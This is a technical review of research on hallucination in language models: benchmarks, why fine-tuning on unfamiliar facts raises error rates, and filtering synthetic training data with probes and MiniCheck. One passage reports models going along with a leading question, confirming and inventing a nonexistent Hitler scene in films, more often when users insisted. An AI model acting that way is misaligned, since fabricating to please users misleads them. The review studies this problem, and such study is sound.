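OpenAI used to lead its hallucination results with biographies, but those in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. In these conversations, GPT-6 Astra made errors less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated the reported error less often. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use, because the test consists of cases where models had already failed. The rates can therefore be used to compare the two models, but not to estimate how much of a biography is wrong.

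*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found much worse results for leading models. It used 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model asked follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a judge, also a language model, fetched the sources and read them in full. A claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. On average across the four subjects, about 60% of claims by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed without web search, and about 30% failed with it.

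Many of these failures would not show up in a biography test. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA's designers required answers that do not change over time. A model working from memory can also attach the wrong reference to a true statement, which counts as a hallucination here. Fan and colleagues chose obscure material because they thought the older tests had become too easy. They note that the GPT-5 models' hallucination rates on LongFact are as low as around 1%, even without browsing.

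### Obscure subjects and long answers

Chat models make far more unsupported claims in biographies of less famous people. When Min and colleagues grouped people by how often their names occurred in pretraining text, the supported share of ChatGPT's claims fell from 80% for the most common names to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI could look people up, but its supported share still fell by half.

A model's score can therefore depend heavily on which names are in the test. Going by ChatGPT's figures, the same model would score 80% on a test of only famous people, 16% on a test of only obscure people, and 48% on an even mixture. Most people with a Wikipedia page are not famous, so the 932 names from Wikidata are probably on the harder side. That would explain some of the low scores in the biography row of Newman and colleagues' results.

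Biographies seem to be harder for chat models than other factual writing. In OpenAI's table, the same grader finds two to five times as many errors in biographies as in answers about LongFact objects. All four of Luo and colleagues' models also scored lower on biographies than on any of the other four tests. The smallest Qwen model scored 35 on biographies and between 64 and 71 on the others. Biographies consist largely of dates, places, schools and job titles, which a model can't work out from general knowledge if it never memorised them.

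Becker and colleagues' results on their second test, WildHalu, support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The test covers 500 subjects from fields such as computing, finance and geography. Qwen 3 Instruct refused only 85 requests, and 85.9% of its claims had support, compared with 60.5% for biographies. The higher figure is unexpected because about half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page, and Fan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models make more errors about such subjects. However, the WildHalu verifier could use Google results, while the biography verifier had only the person's Wikipedia page. Becker and colleagues didn't run either test with the other's evidence, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the subjects and how much from the evidence.

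Accuracy tends to fall over the course of an answer. Min and colleagues found this for all three systems they studied and offered two likely reasons. Biographies usually open with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. For example, a model that wrongly calls someone a painter may then invent paintings. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations also became more common in later turns of a conversation.

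Length is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different models, though. Of the three models Newman and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the longest biographies and had the highest share of supported claims. Mistral wrote the shortest plot summaries, at ten claims each, and only 13.6% of those claims had support. Asking a model for more detail usually lowers its accuracy, but one model may write more than another because it has learned more facts.

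### Plots from memory

Plot scores range from 13.6% for Mistral to 47.4% for Llama, a much wider range than on the other two tasks. Newman and colleagues don't explain why. The reference text may lower all three scores, because it is a summary and leaves out minor scenes that a model might correctly recall.

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, had six models write detailed plot summaries of well-known books from memory, five times each. The same models then compared the summaries with ones from SparkNotes, a commercial study guide, and scored them from 1 to 10. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and the best, *Pride and Prejudice*, averaged 7.46. Scores for the same book varied a lot, with a standard deviation of around 20% to 30%. A book's genre, period and length made no noticeable difference to its scores.

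On this scale, a 6 means the summary has most of the main plot points but misses key details or characters. A summary can therefore lose points for omissions without stating anything false, so the scores can't be converted into a share of unsupported claims. The experiment is more useful for showing the limits of automatic measures. All six models scored close to 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but the judges sometimes gave very different marks to summaries with nearly identical similarity scores.

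For the leading models of 2025, the closest evidence comes from Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*. They used 1,000 highly rated films and the 1,000 most downloaded novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Five models each wrote two true and two false statements about every work. All five then labelled the whole collection without seeing the intended answers:

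| Model | Agreement on films | Agreement on novels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 89.7% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 90.6% | 90.3% |

Guessing would score about 50%, and the percentages leave out statements for which the model answered "I don't know". The answer key also came from the models, so a disagreement may mean that the model that wrote the statement was wrong. DeepSeek Reasoner disagreed with its own answer key on about 8% of the film statements it had written, and GPT-5 on about 1%. Judging a statement is also easier than writing a summary, because the statement already contains the names and events. Large models probably know famous plots far better than Mistral-7B-Instruct knew its 301 titles, but these results don't give an error rate for a summary written from memory.

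The wording of a question can raise that error rate sharply. Dutta and colleagues chatted with each model about a film and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". About 11.6% of the films contain such a reference, but GPT-5 confirmed that there was one in 46% of the films, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50% and DeepSeek Reasoner in 58.5%. When the user insisted, GPT-5's figure rose to 68%. In one conversation, a GPT model invented a plausible scene for *Good Will Hunting*, which contains no Hitler reference. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference in only 7.8% of the films, less than the true share, so it must have missed some real ones. Newman and colleagues' requests contain no false suggestions like the one in the Hitler question, so their baseline error rates are probably lower than some users would see with the same models.

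### Medical answers and the size of the error

A wrong date for the first description of a disease and a wrong dose each count as one unsupported claim, so the percentages in Newman and colleagues' table don't show how many of the errors in medical text are dangerous.

In *OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), three doctors from Seoul National University Hospital compared GPT-4's answers to patients' questions with answers written by medical experts. They chose the better answer on each of nine criteria, including the likelihood and extent of possible harm. They preferred GPT-4's answers for their reasoning and judged them to have less irrelevant material, fewer important omissions and a lower likelihood of harm. These preferences don't show how often GPT-4 made errors or how many were serious, because both answers in a pair could contain a dangerous claim, or neither could.

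Jeong and colleagues also used an automatic measure called "hallucination". Unlike FActScore, it starts with a list of statements that a good answer should contain, for example that a patient should talk to a doctor before stopping the antidepressant Lexapro. It then measures the share of these statements that the model contradicts. If a model invents a side effect unrelated to any of them, its score doesn't change.

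OpenAI's published medical results for GPT-6 Astra come from HealthBench, which awards points when an answer meets set criteria. Longer answers can earn more points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the version designed for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 after the adjustment, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. An answer can earn points for useful advice and still contain a false statement, so these scores don't measure the percentage of claims that were wrong.

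OpenAI separated major errors from minor ones in an earlier chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-4o made at least one major error in 20.6% of its responses, and gpt-5-thinking did so in 4.8%. The share of incorrect claims fell less steeply, from 12.9% to 4.5%. A claim-level rate can therefore understate an improvement in major errors, and it could also hide a deterioration. However, the prompts represented ChatGPT conversations in general, and the models could search the web. It is still unknown what proportion of errors could hurt a patient when a model explains lymphogranuloma venereum from memory.

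## Why can fine-tuning on true text make a model less accurate?

In Newman and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia's plot summaries nearly halved the factuality of Llama-2-7B-Chat's own plot summaries. Mistakes in Wikipedia can't explain a drop of that size, so researchers have looked at how well the model had already learned the facts in its fine-tuning text. Training on unfamiliar facts might lead the model to state things it hasn't learned, damage other facts it has stored, or make stored facts harder to retrieve. These explanations overlap, and more than one could apply to the same model. Most of the evidence comes from questions that can be answered in a few words, so it may apply only partly to biographies and plot summaries.

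### Learned guessing

Suppose a training biography says that a botanist the model has never encountered was born in 1871. Nothing in the model's parameters links her name to that year, but the model can easily learn that biographies of obscure botanists include a birth year, often in the nineteenth century. When asked about another obscure botanist, it may then give a similar year.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this idea into a hypothesis about loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. A model that can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar example can still lower its total loss by learning one distribution of answers for all of them:

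P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples,

where sᵢ is the target answer for example i and L is the loss. The question itself doesn't appear in the formula, so Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning, it is simply the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If 30% of those answers are "actor", the blind guess is "actor" 30% of the time.

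To test the hypothesis, they changed the answers to the unfamiliar examples and kept the rest of the training the same. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct letters were spread evenly over all four options. In the other, half the unfamiliar questions had B as the answer and half had C. Both models usually chose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's towards half B and half C.

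Kang and colleagues then used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model instead said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. As a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions. That model also learned to say "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

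Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess on a four-option question averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, and abstained when that answer scored 0.

These experiments show convincingly where a model's answers come from when it hasn't learned the right one. They don't explain why it would get worse at questions it used to answer correctly. They also don't fully fit the plot result, because Llama-2-7B-Chat already wrote a summary for every title before fine-tuning. Training on the Wikipedia summaries could still have led it to make up names and events where it had previously been vague.

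### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested whether the loss reaches facts that a model already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions built from Wikidata. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

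| Category | Correct answers | Example | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | the most likely answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | the most likely answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | only a sampled answer is ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

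They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each category, always with correct answers. The table shows accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point (after five to ten passes through the training data) and after 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised everything:

| Training facts | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
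|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorising true facts it hadn't known, the model failed on over 40% of the questions it had answered reliably before. The harm came late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped early, removing the unknown examples from a mixed training set made almost no difference.

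A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. With a half-and-half mixture, U rises from near zero to 0.5 during training, which should cost about four points. In practice, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The model trained on MaybeKnown facts did better overall than the one trained on HighlyKnown facts, the best-known group, because it answered more of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly (69.9% against 60.1%). Filtering out every fact a model is slightly unsure about may therefore remove useful training data.

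Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unknown answers in the mixed set with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training without the replacement, wrong answers fell from 61% to about 21% of all questions, and right answers fell from 39% to about 34%.

The model also became less accurate on some kinds of questions that were not in the training data. For example, training it on unfamiliar facts about where places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without the relevant knowledge, much as Kang and colleagues suggest. But a default way of answering unfamiliar questions shouldn't affect facts that the model could recall every time.

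### New facts that damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argued in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that the loss of accuracy comes mainly from interference between new and old facts. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it memorised the Unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%.

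Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts did much more harm when the new names resembled real ones. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model memorised both kinds completely, but accuracy on known facts fell by about 39 points with a million name-like places and by about four with a million random identifiers. This difference counts against two other explanations. If the cause were a general habit of guessing, any unknown fact should do similar harm, and if the model were running out of storage, the harm should depend on the number of new facts.

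They also made names that were partly place-like and partly random. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
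|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Place-like, two pieces replaced at random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Place-like, one piece replaced at random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains why similarity should matter. Suppose that the network stores each fact as a link between a representation of the place and a representation of its country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then changes the scores of possible answers for Milan too, by roughly

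learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when it scores Greece higher than Italy as the answer. When a model is fine-tuned on many new facts, the disturbance to this answer should grow with the number of facts times their average squared overlap with Milan.

This account is only a rough guide. A million random identifiers did less than half as much damage as 10,000 place-like names. If we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps, the identifiers should have done far more damage, since there are a hundred times as many of them and their squared overlap is only about 60% smaller. Much of the measured similarity must therefore be harmless, perhaps because almost all text shares it.

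Another weakness of the experiment is that random identifiers look nothing like ordinary names, so the model might learn to guess only when it sees one. The partly random names make this less likely but don't rule it out, because they also look less like real places as they become more random.

### Self-distillation and attention-only training

If interference is the problem, it should be possible to teach new facts while protecting old ones. Kaplan and colleagues did this with *self-distillation*. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, with an extra penalty whenever its probabilities for the next piece of text moved away from the frozen copy's:

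total loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy,

where λ, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on held-out known facts ended only about two points below its peak, at 91%. The model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, compared with 95% under ordinary training.

Penalties that kept the model's parameters close to their old values worked much less well, with held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. In the test with 10,000 invented places, protecting the 76 most likely pieces of text at each position was enough, while protecting 76 random ones had no effect. Keeping the model's old ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy over Greece for Milan, seems to matter most.

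*Attention-only training* is simpler and suits cases where the model needs no new facts. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which store much of its factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts, but learned only 1% of the unknown facts. The same approach did not work on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, so they had to restrict training to a single part of the attention mechanism. Self-distillation worked on both models, leaving them two to three points below copies trained only on known facts, compared with 11 to 12 points under ordinary training.

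They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts finished 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. But the test had only 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions. Accuracy also rose before it fell with ordinary training, and it ended only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where it started. On a separate test of instruction following, self-distillation did about as well as ordinary training, and attention-only training did slightly worse.

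Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. Compared with before fine-tuning, accuracy in the main experiment fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones. Biographies of minor figures probably depend heavily on MaybeKnown facts.

### Facts that are stored but hard to retrieve

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) describes how fine-tuning could make a model stop using a fact it still stores. To answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the model can use what it has stored about Wallock, or it can take a shortcut and name a common occupation, such as actor, based only on the type of question. If the model has stored little about him, training on the correct answer strengthens the shortcut. Because all questions about occupations have the same form, the model then pays less attention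 to the name in every one of them.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that a model with a single attention layer can lose a fact in this way if its attention on the name falls to d/S or below, where S is how strongly the model has stored the fact and d is a constant. A fact stored half as strongly needs twice as much attention on the name. Training on obscure facts should therefore do most harm to other obscure facts, even though all of them remain in the parameters.

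To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 7B on questions whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set asked about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones. The test questions had other answers, so the shortcut could only lower accuracy. The model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%. The two models scored about the same on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, and the gap widened as the test included less popular ones. The second model's attention to the names was also weaker, as the theory predicts.

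Training on more true examples could make a model less accurate. On history questions from MMLU, Ghosal and colleagues measured 61.4% accuracy after training Llama 7B on the more familiar half of the examples, 58.8% after training on all of them, and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half.

*From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the facts survive. Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.3% of new questions correctly after fine-tuning on known facts and 28.3% after fine-tuning on unknown ones. Adding a few worked examples before each question raised the scores to 43.5% and 41.6%, shrinking the gap from 12 points to two. Examples in a prompt can't restore facts that training has erased, so the smaller gap suggests that the facts were still in the model.

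Large models also have trouble retrieving facts even without further fine-tuning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original article up to where the fact appears. To count the fact as known, they also required the model to answer four ordinary questions about it correctly, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model had to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

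The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. When the reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. A page's popularity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited.

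Calderon and colleagues' definitions make the gap look larger, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once in the original context, but counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Missing knowledge is also a bigger problem for smaller models. Even Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had not stored 23% of the facts, and the models in Newman and colleagues' experiment are smaller and older.

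### Where the predictions differ

The tests with random identifiers most clearly distinguish guessing from interference. If the model were learning a general habit of guessing, training on any kind of unknown name should produce it, but the damage depended almost entirely on whether the names resembled real ones, which favors interference. The success of replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" fits either explanation, because the replacement removes both the guesses and the new facts.

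Kaplan and colleagues spread the answers for random identifiers evenly over many countries, so the model had no common answer to use as the shortcut that Ghosal and colleagues describe. Otherwise, that shortcut would seem likely to cause damage here too, because the model has stored nothing about the identifiers. A better test would be to train a model on random identifiers that are nearly all in one country.

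The harm also shrinks as the test questions become less like the training questions. In the formula that Gekhman and colleagues fitted, the penalty for unknown facts drops from 8.3 to 3.0 on kinds of questions outside the training data. Gong and colleagues found a gap of only about one point when they trained Llama on short Wikidata questions and tested it on MMLU. These results are evidence against a general habit of guessing, but they are consistent with a habit limited to a particular kind of question.

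Interference and poor retrieval are harder to separate because, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, interference may make a fact harder to retrieve without erasing it. Adding worked examples to the questions that the model could no longer answer after learning the invented places could help to settle whether the facts were erased or only harder to retrieve.

### Biographies and medical answers

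*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies focused mainly on questions answered from memory. The effect of training on unknown facts may be weaker in longer text. When Gong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on biographies, the version trained on known material had a FActScore of 58.3 and the one trained on unknown material 55.5. That gap was 2.8 points, compared with 12 on short questions. Training for longer lowered both scores by more than eight points, so training length mattered more than whether the facts were familiar.

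Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, found much larger differences with Llama-3-8B:

| Training text | Biography claims supported | Claims per biography | Medical claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% |
| Wikipedia, familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% |
| Invented subjects | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% |
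| Invented subjects, with the facts taught first | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% |

Training on familiar people raised the share of supported claims mainly by making the biographies shorter. Compared with training on all the Wikipedia text, the number of unsupported claims per biography fell from about 14 to nine, while the number of supported claims fell only slightly, to about six.

Two rows of the table cover invented people, who are unfamiliar to the model by design. Ordinary training on their biographies halved the share of supported claims compared with training on Wikipedia text. Liu and colleagues then separated learning the facts from learning to write the biographies. They first taught the model the invented facts using a small, removable set of extra parameters. With those in place, they trained a second set to write the biographies, then removed the first. The resulting model wrote more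 accurate biographies of real people than any other version in the table, although its biography training covered only invented people.

This is strong evidence that unfamiliar facts can make long answers less accurate, but it doesn't show how, because teaching the facts first has two effects. It avoids training the model to guess, and it keeps the new facts out of the parameters that remain.

Training only on familiar subjects can make a model less accurate. In the medical results, it lowered the share of supported claims by four points. Most of the medical terms may already have been familiar enough to Llama-3-8B that dropping examples did more harm than good.

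Most of these experiments also started from base models, while Newman and colleagues started from chat models. Gong and colleagues found that, on short questions, the gap between training on known and unknown facts was usually smaller for chat models than for base models. It was 10 points instead of 12 for Llama, and 9 instead of 15 for Mistral.

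## How is synthetic training data generated and filtered?

If training on unfamiliar facts leads a model to make unsupported claims, a developer can try training it only on things it has already learned. The model's own answers are an obvious source, but most of their claims may be unsupported. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues therefore filter these answers claim by claim and train the model on paragraphs rebuilt from the claims that pass.

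### From a raw answer to a training paragraph

Suppose the training set includes Ragna Stolpevik, the invented botanist. Mistral-7B-Instruct answers the prompt "Tell me a bio of Ragna Stolpevik" ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely continuation, while at 0.7 the answers vary, so one may give her birth year as 1871 and another as 1874.

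Mistral then splits each answer into atomic claims, guided by eight worked examples. Suppose that one of the ten answers is the biography with eight claims from the earlier example. Each filter gives every claim a score between 0 and 1 and keeps those above 0.5 (the scores here are invented):

| Claim | External filter | Internal filter |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| She was Norwegian | 0.97 | 0.93 |
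| Her birth year was 1871 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| She studied mosses | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| She studied lichens | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| She came from Bergen | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| She died in 1952 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Her first paper appeared under her brother's name | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The external filter keeps the five claims that the encyclopedia article supports. The internal filter keeps four, including the wrong birthplace, and drops the correct birth year.

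Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer chat model from Meta, receives a list of the surviving claims and instructions to write them as a natural paragraph without adding or removing information. After the internal filter, it might write, "Ragna Stolpevik was a Norwegian botanist from Bergen who studied mosses." If no claims survive, the training answer is a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about Ragna Stolpevik." The procedure therefore teaches a model which claims to make, and also to write less and sometimes decline to answer.

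Newman and colleagues print training paragraphs on actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. The paragraph made from Mistral's own text with the external filter lists the drugs 5-fluorouracil and imiquimod, along with freezing and surgery. After the internal filter, the corresponding sentence has only the phrase "treatment options are available".

### Checking claims against a reference text

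The external filter, MiniCheck, compares each claim with the subject's whole reference text. *MiniCheck* reports that "contradicted" and "not mentioned" both counted as unsupported during the filter's training. The filter therefore removes both kinds.

Newman and colleagues count externally filtered text as 100% supported, but this is true only by definition. MiniCheck accepts about 30 of every 100 claims in Mistral's original biographies. If it mislabels 17% of supported and unsupported claims alike, as in the earlier correction, about 16 of those 30 would be supported and 14 unsupported. Nearly half of the "verified" claims would then be unsupported. The real share is probably lower, because the experiment often keeps only the highest-scoring claims, and the 17% comes from tests on other models' biographies. Still, the external filter makes errors, so comparing it with the internal filter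 is not a comparison of perfectly true text with partly false text.

### Reading the model's hidden states

The internal filter is a probe that reads the hidden states of the model under training. To score the claim about mosses, Newman and colleagues feed the model the original prompt followed by the claim, then record the hidden state at the claim's last token. A language model reads from left to right, so only at that point has it processed the whole claim. The hidden state is a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Mistral's case. The probe uses logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

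probability that the claim is supported = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the sum of their products.

A model computes a new hidden state in each layer. Newman and colleagues found that probes worked best in the early-middle layers and chose layer 15, about halfway through Mistral's 32. Leaving out the prompt made the probes less accurate, presumably because a claim such as "She studied mosses" means little without a name.

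The probe is trained on examples labelled by MiniCheck, so in that sense the internal filter isn't independent of the external one. Newman and colleagues still treat the internal filter as a measure of the information stored in the model, because the training examples concern a separate set of subjects. A probe trained on 250 other people can't have memorised what Stolpevik studied, so any information about her must come from the model's hidden state. But the probe could learn that some kinds of claims are usually supported. If "She was a botanist" resembles many supported claims in the training examples, it may pass even when the model has no information about her.

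Other research suggests that probes can detect invented content, but with many mistakes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), simple probes had an AUC above 0.85 on long answers, meaning that, given one invented and one genuine entity, they would rank the invented one as more suspicious at least 85% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, the best probes caught only about two-thirds of the invented ones.

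Probes also tend to work poorly outside the task they were trained on. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on three tasks in which a model writes from supplied material, and found them reliable within each task but not across tasks. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that probes transfer between similar tasks but fail on very different ones. Newman and colleagues avoid the problem by training a separate probe for each of 18 combinations of model, task and text source. The probe for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Wikipedia biographies rejected every claim, so the experiment has no result for that combination.

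Filters can also estimate what a model knows from the probabilities it gives to words or from its answers to repeated questions.

### Two sources, two filters and equal length

To separate the effect of the text's source from that of the filter, Newman and colleagues applied each of the two filters to both Wikipedia text and the model's own text. For biographies, the Wikipedia training text came only from the opening section of each article, although the filters' labels drew on the whole article.

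Comparing the internal filter directly with MiniCheck would have been unfair because the internal filter's probes reject more claims. The paragraphs it filtered would be shorter, and a model trained on them would learn to write shorter answers. Newman and colleagues found in pilot experiments that length affected factuality, so the internal filter might have looked better just because it removed more text.

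They therefore gave every version of a training text the same number of claims, p, which is the smallest number that survives in any of the four versions. Suppose that the opening of Stolpevik's encyclopedia article contains 11 claims and the probe accepts six of them. With the five and four claims that survive from the model's own answer, p is then four:

| Source | Filter | Claims that pass | Which four remain |
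|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | External | 11 | the first four in the article |
| Encyclopedia | Internal | 6 | the four with the highest probe scores |
| Model's answer | External | 5 | the four with the highest MiniCheck scores |
| Model's answer | Internal | 4 | all four |

MiniCheck doesn't check the encyclopedia's claims, because Newman and colleagues assume they are all correct. The external filter removes the claim about lichens, which had the lowest score of the five, from the model's answer.

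A fifth version keeps p randomly chosen claims from the model's answer. It tests how much a model gains from training on shorter text alone. If random selection worked as well as the two filters, there would be no reason to check the claims.

The filtered versions have equal numbers of claims but differ in which claims they keep. The externally filtered Wikipedia text keeps the first p claims, while the others keep the highest-scoring ones. For a plot, the first claims may cover only the start of the story. The printed training summary of *Animal Farm* that keeps the first claims ends with Napoleon educating the puppies, whereas the probe-filtered version of the same Wikipedia text continues until the pigs resemble humans. Part of the drop in Llama's plot accuracy after training on Wikipedia summaries could therefore come from how the summaries were shortened, though nobody has tested this.

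The rule may also spread refusals from one version to another. If the probe rejects every claim in a model's answer, p is zero, and the rule, taken literally, would turn the Wikipedia version into a refusal too. That would explain why Mistral declined 27% of biography requests after training on Wikipedia text, even though every person in the training set has a Wikipedia page.

### Training sizes and settings

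Newman and colleagues kept the subjects for fine-tuning, for training the probes and for testing separate. With ten answers per subject, the generated training sets were fairly large:

| Task | Subjects for fine-tuning | Generated answers | Subjects for training probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 7,207 people | 72,070 | 250 |
| Plots | 2,257 titles | 22,570 | 151 |
| Medical terms | 500 terms | 5,000 | 199 |

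In principle, the internal filter needs much less human-written text than the external one. With reference texts for 250 people, a developer could train a probe and then use it to filter biographies of thousands of others. The reduction is smaller for medical terms, where the probes used 199 reference texts for 500 training subjects. The experiment didn't fully test this advantage, because setting p required a reference text for every training subject.

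For the fine-tuning, Newman and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the idea that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to its parameters. Most of those parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ with

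W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A,

where A and B are two much smaller matrices, r (the rank) sets their size, and α sets the strength of the change. B starts out as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only A and B.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. Newman and colleagues set r to 8, so A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original matrix. Hu and colleagues used this method on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by about two-thirds.

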